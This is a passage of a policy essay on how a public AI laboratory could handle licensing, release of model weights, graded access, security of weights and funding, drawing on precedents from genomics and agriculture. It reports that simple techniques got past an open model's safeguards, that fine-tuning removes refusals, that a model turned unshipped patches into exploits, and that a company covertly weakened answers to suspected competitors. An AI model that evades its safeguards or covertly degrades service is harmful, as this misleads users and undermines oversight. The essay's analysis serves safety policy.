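Unlike a gene sequence, a safety test can become useless if it is published in full, because a model trained on the answers may pass without being safe. The laboratory could publish the method and some sample questions, and let approved testers use the rest under contract. Any developer could still sell a model that had passed.

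Weights raise the hardest questions, even leaving aside whether they are safe to release. If they were in the public domain, a company could improve the model slightly, keep the improved version secret and charge for it. A licence could forbid this, or it could follow the milder approach of the seed contract. A company that published its improved weights would then owe nothing, while one that kept them closed would pay a share of sales or report how the model had failed in use. This duty could also be limited to companies above a certain size. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 let most companies use the weights commercially but required any with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

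These terms would be hard to enforce. Even a little further training changes the weights, so a ban on claiming the model "in the form received" would protect only the original file. A developer could also avoid the terms through distillation, which doesn't require copying the file. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, a licence may bind only those who agreed to it, as Celera's did.

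Royalties would not pay for the laboratory either. The Centre for Future Generations' design would cost at least €10 billion a year, and covering that with a 0.77% royalty would require €1.3 trillion in annual sales. Reports of failures would probably be worth more to a safety laboratory than royalties, although the wheat network's experience suggests that many users wouldn't send them.

Williams's results are evidence more against licences that each user must negotiate than against licences in general. The seed contract avoids this problem because a breeder knows the price before starting work and doesn't have to reveal an idea to get permission. An AI consortium that wanted to impose duties on users of its weights should likewise publish one short contract with fixed terms, and state plainly what academics may do.

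Exclusive rights would make sense in a few cases. A company might spend two years and a lot of money testing a medical version of a public model for use in Kenya, only for a competitor to copy it on the day of approval. A three-year exclusive right to sell that version there, with CGIAR's exceptions for public research and emergencies, would solve the problem.

Member governments will probably want early access for their own companies. Germany's plan for its genome data would have held the data back for up to nine months in total, which is a long time in AI. The other genome funders could threaten to exclude Germany because other laboratories could have sequenced its share. Members of an AI consortium would have much less leverage over a country that housed its only data centre, so they should settle the release terms before they choose the host.

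## Open release when the product can be misused

CGIAR and the genome laboratories could give their work away partly because it was hard to use for harm. Improved wheat has few harmful uses. DNA sequences carry more risk, and public databases have held the sequence of the smallpox virus since the 1990s, but making a virus from it takes a laboratory and years of training. A capable AI model supplies some of the skill needed for misuse. A model that can find software flaws for programmers to fix can also find them for criminals.

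A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a developer who releases the weights gives up these options permanently. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored. A little further training is often enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

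Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the same argument three years earlier and contrasted AI with ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a security flaw in a program, its programmers can usually write a patch, so openness tends to help defenders. Flaws in a model are slower to find and harder to fix, and a criminal who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the fix.

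### The case for releasing weights

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who can only send a model questions see just its answers, but with the weights they can study what happens inside it and measure how easily its safeguards can be removed. AISI's transparency team needs open weights for some of its work. Researchers who depend on a company's permission are in a weaker position. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on public AI, that outside auditors often can't tell which version of a model they are testing or whether customers get the same one. The company can also cut off their access.

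Weights alone don't allow full scrutiny, because they don't include the training data or the methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source AI requires. It also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. So a public laboratory can be far more open than the companies that release weights, even if its model is less capable.

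The political argument is about who controls the technology. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes a policy that let Anthropic quietly weaken its product's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. The essay objects mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. It proposes a well-funded research commons with access to the best models, but rejects "openness at all costs". That position is compatible with a laboratory that shares control without publishing every file.

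Open release also benefits ordinary users. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model once the hospital has built a service on it.

### The case for holding weights back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar strengths. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

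Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, but others have found similar results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier version of Z.ai's model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. AISI also reports that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models.

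As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find serious flaws in widely used software, but it is rarely enough to fix them and get everyone to install the fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an experiment on its page *Open-weight models* in which GLM-5.3 exploited this delay. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped and turned them into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

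Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, thinks people exaggerated the danger. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim, but he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

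Neither the calm September nor the October disclosures settle the argument. Defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws for months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the calm may show that their head start worked, but it doesn't show what would have happened in April without one. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because flaws become public both when defenders find them and when attackers use them. A count of successful attacks by the kind of model used would be much better evidence, but attackers seldom disclose their methods.

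A head start also helps defenders less in biology. Software companies can send out a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best and has to reach billions of people. Delaying open release by half a year might therefore be a reasonable policy for a model that is good at hacking but a poor one for a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

### How far open models trail closed ones

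The risk a public laboratory adds by releasing a model depends on what people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index, and the leading closed model scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

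Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on cybersecurity tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below two closed models from April, while the two leading closed models scored 171. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

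CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the opposite pattern in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In general ability, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model six months older, but in hacking it matched one only four months older.

| Who measured | When | General lag | Lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average | – |
| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
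| AISI | July 2026 | – | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | – | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months | – |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests. All these estimates compare only released models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

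Suppose a closed model reaches some dangerous ability on day 0 and an open model matches it L days later. If a public laboratory releases equally capable weights on day t, attackers get the ability L − t days earlier than they otherwise would, or no earlier if t is greater than L. With Raschka's lag of 93 days, a release on day 30 adds 63 days of exposure. With a lag of six and a half months, as in Epoch AI's cybersecurity figures, the same release adds about 170 days. If the laboratory waited until a comparable open model existed, its release would add almost no exposure.

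In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this reasoning further and argues that open models have already ended the debate over restricting AI's hacking ability. That may be true of the abilities closed models had last winter, but it doesn't follow for the models that now score 171, whose weights nobody can download.

The calculation treats L as fixed, but L depends on a few companies that could stop releasing weights next year. It also depends on the public laboratory itself, because other developers could build on its releases and reach the next level sooner. If every developer assumes that another is about to release the same thing, all of them will release early, and each will think it has added no risk.

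Delaying release also reduces the benefit, because a model that matches what people can already download gives honest users few new abilities. The release can still provide the training data, code and documentation that companies leave out, and these are worth almost as much to researchers six months later.

### Biology's locked databases

The Bermuda Principles covered a reference sequence rather than patients' records. When scientists began comparing thousands of people's DNA to find the causes of disease, they restricted access to the individual records but published seemingly anonymous averages, which showed how common each genetic variant was in a group such as a thousand people with diabetes.

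In 2008 Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed that they weren't. Someone who already had a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person was in the group, and so perhaps that he or she had diabetes. One person in a thousand barely moves any single average, but all the small shifts lean towards that person's own variants, so they add up. The signal exceeds chance by roughly

√(number of independent markers ÷ number of people)

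standard errors. For 100 markers and 1,000 people this is about 0.3, which reveals nothing. For 50,000 markers it is about 7, which is close to certainty.

NIH promptly moved the averages behind controlled access. Ten years later it decided the risk was low enough to reopen most of them, but it kept the controls for sensitive groups. An AI laboratory could follow this sequence only if it started with the weights closed.

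To get controlled data from NIH, a senior scientist describes the planned research and an official at the scientist's institution co-signs the application. A committee of NIH staff then checks whether the plan fits what the participants agreed to. If they consented only to diabetes research, the committee should refuse a study of Alzheimer's disease, however good it is. Successful applicants promise not to identify anyone or pass on the data, and they report to NIH each year.

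The procedure often takes weeks and sometimes months. A team that wants to combine ten datasets may need approval from several committees, and a student can't apply alone. Since January 2025, NIH has also expected users to meet a demanding federal standard for computer security, which a large university can afford more easily than a small one.

Around the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. GISAID, a flu database that opened in 2008, offered countries like Indonesia better terms. Users must register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, try to collaborate with them and not pass the data to outsiders. These terms are lighter than the plant treaty's because they require no payment. By 2023 laboratories had deposited more than 15 million coronavirus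 genomes in the database. Without a promise of credit, many laboratories might not have shared their data so quickly.

GISAID also shows how a gatekeeper can lose trust. In March 2023 it temporarily suspended scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the market in Wuhan, accusing them of breaking its terms, which they denied. *Science* reported that year that other users had lost access without a clear explanation and that outsiders couldn't tell who made the decisions.

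### Graded access to AI

Seger and colleagues recommend staged release and controlled access for researchers as alternatives to publishing a model's weights. A public laboratory could use these methods while publishing its safety work openly.

| Product | Who gets it | Who decides | Closest precedent in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods, findings and most tests | Everyone, as soon as they are ready | Nobody, since release is automatic | Daily posting of genome sequence |
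| Models no more dangerous than existing open ones | Everyone, with data and code | The scientific panel, after testing | The averages that NIH reopened |
| More capable models | Vetted researchers, on the laboratory's computers | An access committee | Patients' genetic records |
| Models with dangerous abilities that no open model has | A few staff, plus vetted defenders who can use the model but not copy it | The members, on the panel's advice | Live smallpox virus, which only two laboratories officially hold |

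The top row needs a small exception. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens may contain dangerous information, so only approved testers should have the questions.

In the third row, researchers would work inside the laboratory's system, where they could read the model's internal workings and retrain copies of it. They could take home their results but not the weights. This would allow most of the research that needs weights, though it wouldn't help a hospital that wants its own copy. OpenAI and Anthropic already run a simpler version of the bottom row, requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

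An AI access committee would have a harder job than NIH's, which compares a research plan with a consent form, because there is no equivalent document defining which experiments on a model are acceptable. The committee would have to ask who the applicants are, whether they need this model or could use a weaker one, and whether publishing the result would help attackers. Reasonable people will disagree about the last point, especially for research on how safeguards fail.

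The committee would also have to decide quickly. Open models are about three months behind, so a researcher who waits three months for permission gets a model hardly better than one anyone can download by then. The committee could save time by vetting people rather than projects, as NIH's All of Us programme does for much of its health data. Researchers whose institutions have signed an agreement complete training once and can then start new studies on the programme's own platform without a fresh application.

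The laboratory's managers shouldn't do the vetting, because they would be tempted to refuse critics. National governments have their own biases. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases, regardless of their research topic. A single host government could do the same to a consortium's members. It would be harder to misuse a committee of scientists from several countries that had to decide each case by a deadline, give written reasons for refusals and allow independent appeals. Members could still exclude an applicant on security grounds, but only if several of them agreed, so that one country couldn't shut out a rival's universities.

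### Whether it would still be a commons

The laboratory can restrict access and still be a commons. The first design principle in Garrido-Merchán's list of those Ostrom found in long-lived commons is a clear boundary around the resource and who may use it. Others include monitoring, penalties that grow with the offence and a cheap way to settle disputes. The laboratory could monitor how researchers use its computers and suspend a careless user for a month before banning anyone. It couldn't apply a graduated penalty to a leak of the weights, because the first leak would do all the damage.

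The more demanding principle is that most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this most clearly distinguishes a commons from a company or a regulator. If governments wrote the access rules and researchers only applied for permission, the laboratory would be a state facility with outside users. Giving users elected seats on the body that writes the rules would bring it closer to a commons. The people most exposed to misuse, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals might attack, would still be represented only by their governments, if at all.

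Graded access might prevent the laboratory's work from being certified as a "digital public good", a label the United Nations and its partners give to open software and data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that no AI system has yet qualified. But in the report's foreword, the Asian Development Bank concedes that requiring fully open weights and data could invite misuse, and the report treats openness as a matter of degree. The standard may well change before a public laboratory has anything to submit.

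### Guarding the weights

All of this assumes the laboratory could keep a secret, and multinational projects have a mixed record of doing so. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

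Khan still needed years and many machine parts, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 640 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Sending the file over a gigabit connection would take about 85 minutes. If the laboratory limited its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take six days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. Users would still have enough bandwidth for about 200,000 words a second. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

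Urenco's later practice is a more encouraging precedent. Enrichment plants in the United States and France received its centrifuges as sealed machines, which operators could run without seeing how they worked. An AI laboratory could similarly let its members use the model without giving them copies of the weights. If each site holding a copy had an independent 2% chance of theft each year, ten national copies would create an 18% yearly chance of at least one theft.

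Hiring staff from many countries adds to the risk, because more intelligence services can pressure someone inside. Private AI companies also hire internationally, so a consortium wouldn't be much worse off. It could hire widely for research and let only a small group handle the raw files, with two people approving every transfer. Close allies recognise one another's security clearances, which makes vetting that small group easier. The United States and China don't, and each would regard the other as the most likely thief. A laboratory with both as members could share safety methods and supervised access, but probably couldn't hold weights that either considered a weapon.

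Even good security might not stop the most capable intelligence services. It would still be worth paying for, because a theft by one state gives the weights to one more party, while a public release gives them to everyone, including criminals who could not steal them. But a stolen copy can leak again, as Khan's designs did. Members would therefore need to agree on the level of protection, and have outsiders test it by trying to break in, before a training run began.

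## Whether a public laboratory could keep pace with private AI companies

In the race to sequence the human genome, the public project had far more money than its private rival, Celera. NIH, one of the project's funders, now has about $48 billion a year, while Anthropic alone was spending at an annual rate of $70 billion by the autumn of 2026. A public AI laboratory would have less money than its private competitors, probably much less.

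### The sums side by side

The table converts euros at $1.10 and adjusts the genome project's figure for inflation.

| Who | What the figure covers | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Planned cash and computing time | about 0.4 |
| Human Genome Project | US government funding in 2003, its peak | about 0.8 |
| CGIAR | All funding in 2024 | about 1 |
| CERN | Annual budget | about 1.7 |
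| Centre for Future Generations' design | Proposed cost over three years | 11–13 |
| EU gigafactories | The full €30 billion, if spent by mid-2028 | about 16 |
| Anthropic | Operating costs, at the rate of July to September 2026 | 70 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | 720–740 |

Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts EFAI's first round at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the supermarket chain Lidl's parent group. The rest is presumably public money. The governments also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. At $2 an hour, that would be worth $200 million a year, about as much as the cash. But Paperjam's *IA* reports that the countries have not yet agreed what each will contribute.

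The gigafactories are data centres that companies would build with public help. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026) puts Brussels's own contribution at €5 billion, so the other half of the public money probably comes from the 18 member states taking part. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the total was firm when bidding opened in July, so the table's figure is optimistic.

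The figures for Anthropic's costs come from the prospectus for its planned share sale. Costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the third-quarter rate, the company spends EFAI's yearly resources in about two days. The last row is the sum of the four companies' forecasts, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter. That was 121% of the cash its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and Alphabet sold shares and bonds to raise more.

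These comparisons exaggerate the gap in research spending. Anthropic's costs include answering customers' requests, and the capital spending includes data centres for ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A laboratory that only did research would not have these expenses.

Revenue from customers covers most of Anthropic's costs. The accounts in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply that the company's costs came to about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that revenue covered 96% of them. Anthropic has also raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, by the count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A public laboratory that gave its work away would need taxpayers or donors to cover nearly all of its costs every year, without a financial return.

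### What 100 million GPU-hours amounts to

A year has 8,760 hours, so

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400,

which means that EFAI's yearly allowance equals about 11,400 chips running without pause. It is a serious amount for researchers. Europe's largest AI supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, so EFAI would get the equivalent of nearly half of it.

EFAI's chip allowance is much smaller than what advocates of a "CERN for AI" wanted. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. Each unit contains two AI chips, so this would be about 400,000 chips, or about 35 times EFAI's allowance.

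Private clusters had already reached about that size. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, had 230,000 chips, about 20 times EFAI's number. Anthropic now rents capacity there, and Your AI Reference (2026), a secondary source, cites a CNBC report that the company will pay $1.25 billion a month. If that is right, the €800 million from EFAI's private partners would cover about three weeks of that rent.

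GPU-hours are also an imprecise measure of computation, because chips differ so much in speed. Some of Europe's public supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and each chip in a GB200 unit can do roughly eight times as many calculations per second. EFAI's announcement doesn't specify the chips, but if its hours were all on A100s, the shortfall against the 2024 estimate would be about 280-fold rather than 35-fold.

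An allowance of computing hours also doesn't guarantee access to a large machine. In principle, EFAI could use its full year's hours in four months on 34,000 chips. But no machine in the public network is known to have that many, and if one did, other scientists would have to stop work while EFAI used it. EFAI could run hundreds of medium-sized experiments with hours spread across several countries' supercomputers, but it couldn't simply combine those hours for one big training run.

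### What public and non-profit laboratories have built

The best example of a publicly built model is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its weights, data and training code are all open. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in more than 1,000 languages. They put themselves at a disadvantage that few companies accept by leaving out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even when the request came after the text had been gathered.

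Apertus's technical report estimates that the main training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $18 million at $2 each, excluding salaries and failed experiments. EFAI could afford eleven such runs a year.

On a set of general language tests, the Swiss model Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, a model fourteen months older. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a year older than Apertus, averaged 69.8%. These are the Swiss team's own figures, and the tests were fairly easy. Apertus did much worse than its contemporaries in mathematics and programming, partly because its first version had no post-training that rewards correct answers.

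The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, used less computing and came closer to matching the companies. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025, again with data and code. Ai2 says the whole process of making its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. By Ai2's figures, the model scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, about the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which was seven months older and was trained on six times as much text. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3 scored about 58% and Qwen 3 about 67%.

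Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the same week as Olmo 3 and reported a score of 92% on the hardest part of GPQA. Olmo 3's non-profit developer came close to matching a company's model of similar size for a few million dollars, but remained far behind the frontier.

A rough calculation shows where EFAI might land. Training a model takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus. If EFAI spent its whole yearly allowance on a single run, with chips and efficiency like Apertus's, it could manage about 7 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. A model made this way in 2027 could be much better than GPT-4, since training methods have improved, but the run itself would be a seventh the size of one that a company finished two years earlier.

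The Apertus and Olmo teams had budgets too small to show whether public laboratories can build frontier models, and nobody has given a public laboratory $10 billion a year to try. Even the extra money that Ai2 won in 2025, from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, was $152 million over five years. The two projects do show that competent public and non-profit teams exist and can document everything. Companies still lead even in open weights, as Raschka's comparison showed.

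### Staff and skills

Besides money for chips, a public laboratory would need people who know how to run thousands of them together. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found 55% of top AI talent in the United States and Britain, and they expect companies to outbid a public project. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and EFAI's cash for a year would cover two of these.

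Shares matter more than salaries for attracting researchers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations, nearly twice EFAI's first round. A public laboratory has no shares to give, although EFAI might offer researchers a stake in the start-ups it plans to create.

Public bodies still hire good people. Reddel and Pataki point to Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, well-known safety researchers who joined the British and American AI safety institutes, and suggest using similar figures to attract others. A treaty organisation can also make pay slightly more attractive. CERN's staff, for example, pay no national income tax on their salaries. These attractions probably work better on safety researchers, who often care strongly about the purpose of their work, than on the engineers who keep huge training runs from crashing.

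CERN itself turned to a private company for AI engineering. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, the French AI developer, to build a "Large Physics Model". CERN would supply knowledge of physics, data and experience of large-scale computing, and Mistral would supply skill in training large models. They want one model to learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and then do several jobs, such as identifying particles and flagging unexpected signals, that now require a chain of separate programs.

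CERN has some of the world's best scientific programmers and about a million terabytes of collision data, but it still wanted a partner that had trained large models before, and it reached an agreement with a start-up. CGIAR similarly relied on AI71's engineers for AgriLLM. CERN's use of a start-up for AI help makes "CERN for AI" a slightly odd slogan, but the agreement's significance is limited, because a statement of intent commits neither side to much and CERN has always bought magnets and electronics from industry.

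### Sites and schedules

ITER is the standard warning about joint scientific projects. Seven members (the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) are building this experimental fusion reactor in southern France. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected first operation in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research operations will begin in 2034, 18 years later than the original date.

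The members had already lost a year and a half choosing the site. In December 2003 China and Russia backed the EU's French site, while the United States and South Korea backed Japan's. Japan gave way in June 2005 in exchange for a fifth of the staff posts, which was double its share of the costs. It also got European money for a related facility in Japan and support for a Japanese director general.

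Members of the ITER fusion project contributed mostly parts rather than cash, so that each could give work to its own factories. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the reactor's main vessel, and Europe made the other five. Some arrived slightly out of shape and didn't fit together properly, so workers had to repair them before welding. No manager could move the whole order to one factory, because the division of the work was part of the political deal.

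Building an AI data centre should go much better than building ITER, because a laboratory can order standard chips and servers, while nobody has ever built a reactor like ITER's. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is a fairer comparison. CERN had its own engineers and paid for most of the machine from a central budget. The collider was due in 2005, first ran in 2008, then broke down and did not run again for more than a year. A four-year delay is respectable in particle physics, but a laboratory delayed that long would not stay near the AI frontier.

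Europe has built a large public supercomputer, but more slowly than xAI built its own. The EU's supercomputing partnership chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER in June 2022, and the German chancellor inaugurated the machine more than three years later, in September 2025. In 2024 xAI installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 in 122 days. It saved time partly by using an empty factory and partly by running gas turbines for power, which exposed neighbours to pollution they complained about.

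The EU's AI gigafactories are already late. The European Commission announced €20 billion for them in February 2025. It planned to open formal bidding in early 2026, according to an official statement that Commersant republished, but did not open the call until 30 July. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the sites are due to start operating in mid-2028, over three years after the announcement.

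Seven gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each would have more chips than Reddel and Pataki asked for, and EFAI could in principle rent some of them. But dividing the chips among seven sites is better for governments that each want a site than for a single large training run. Reddel and Pataki would have allowed at most five sites, joined by very fast connections. The chips will also be American, as Stan notes, so European buyers need the US government to keep allowing the sale, whereas the genome laboratories needed only a willing manufacturer. McNeil reports that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

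EFAI also still needs approval. Its founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that several EU countries own together, and the Élysée says the Commission will fast-track it. Like ITER's members, the governments will contribute partly in kind, through time on their own computers, which avoids a dispute over where to build a new one.

### The case for following the leaders

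A public laboratory might not need to keep up. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a science test fell 750-fold, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months. Anthropic's prospectus also shows prices falling. Lower prices on new models and customer discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

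Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using models, but a public laboratory would have to develop one, and training costs fall more slowly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, found that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. If a dollar also buys 40% more computing each year, the cost of training falls roughly fourfold a year.

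Suppose today's best model cost F to develop and a follower has a budget of B. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the follower can afford an equivalent model after

log(F ÷ B) ÷ log(r) years.

If F is $10 billion, including experiments, and B is EFAI's $0.4 billion, the cost has to fall 25-fold. That takes 2.3 years at the fourfold rate and 1.3 years at the 13-fold rate. Each time the leaders double their spending while the follower's budget stays the same, the wait grows by six months at the slower rate or about three months at the faster one.

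The $10 billion figure is only a guess, but experiments cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for a small part of that. A public laboratory following the leading companies could skip some failed experiments if it knew what had worked. But these companies now publish little about their methods, so the laboratory would have to work out much of what they learned from other people's papers or repeat the experiments.

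Starting from another developer's open weights would be far cheaper than training a model from scratch. The best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, and a laboratory could download one today and spend its whole budget on making it safer or improving its Polish. The resulting model would depend on data the company hasn't disclosed, and the laboratory might not get a newer version if the company stopped releasing weights. This risk is acceptable for many uses, as long as the laboratory can still train its own model if it has to.

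The main threat to a follower is that the leaders may speed up. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using its AI to help build the next one, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reports that Anthropic also warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company that uses an unreleased model for its research has a tool that no follower can rent or download. If the tool is good enough, a 1.3-year lag could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

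### Which products need frontier scale

| Product | Does the laboratory need its own frontier model? |
|---|---|
| Safety tests | No, but testers need access to the companies' models |
| Tools for studying a model's inner workings | No; open models are enough to develop them, though they need checking on the best ones |
| Language data and local adaptations | No; an existing open model is a good start |
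| A fully open model for researchers | No; Olmo 3 and Apertus took between 1 and 9 million GPU-hours |
| New kinds of model | Not at first, but a convincing demonstration may need a large run |
| A general model that competes with the best | Yes |
| The world's only advanced AI, as in the MAGIC proposal | Yes, with enough computing to go beyond what companies have |

EFAI's stated aims mostly fall in the fifth row. Its founders say they want to do research that takes too long for venture capital and too much computing for universities, and they advertise this research as going beyond language models. EFAI's resources suit that aim fairly well. A team with a new design could test it at several small sizes and then try one training run larger than GPT-4's. CFG, writing about the earlier version of the plan, also saw an advantage in not competing with the companies, because the laboratory would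 escape the pressure to "release or perish". If the new design worked, a company with more chips could copy it and get most of the benefit.

For safety research, access to frontier models may be more useful than owning one. An evaluator who wants to know whether the newest model deceives its users has to test that model, and a public copy of last year's is a poor substitute. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models without having built any. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host "embedded evaluators". Such access costs a public body perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year in salaries and some computing, compared with billions for building a rival model.

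Access to a company's model depends on the company's goodwill and usually covers only the finished model, but some of the most useful experiments require changing the training. For example, to find out what makes a model start deceiving people, researchers might train twenty versions on slightly different data and see which ones lie. A company is unlikely to retrain its flagship product twenty times for outsiders. Twenty runs the size of Olmo 3's would take about 28 million GPU-hours, well within EFAI's yearly allowance.

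A sensible public laboratory would therefore both own open models of moderate size, which it could change in any way, and negotiate access to the companies' best models to test whether its findings still held there. Such a laboratory could run on something like CGIAR's budget. Governments would need to secure the access, though, and should probably write it into law or into contracts for public computing before the companies have a reason to refuse.

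## Whether a public laboratory would make AI competition safer

A public laboratory that built frontier models would join a race that many people already in it want to slow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for pacing AI development. The signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down alone. Another competitor could easily add to the pressure they describe, unless the others could see that it was not rushing.

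### A race in numbers

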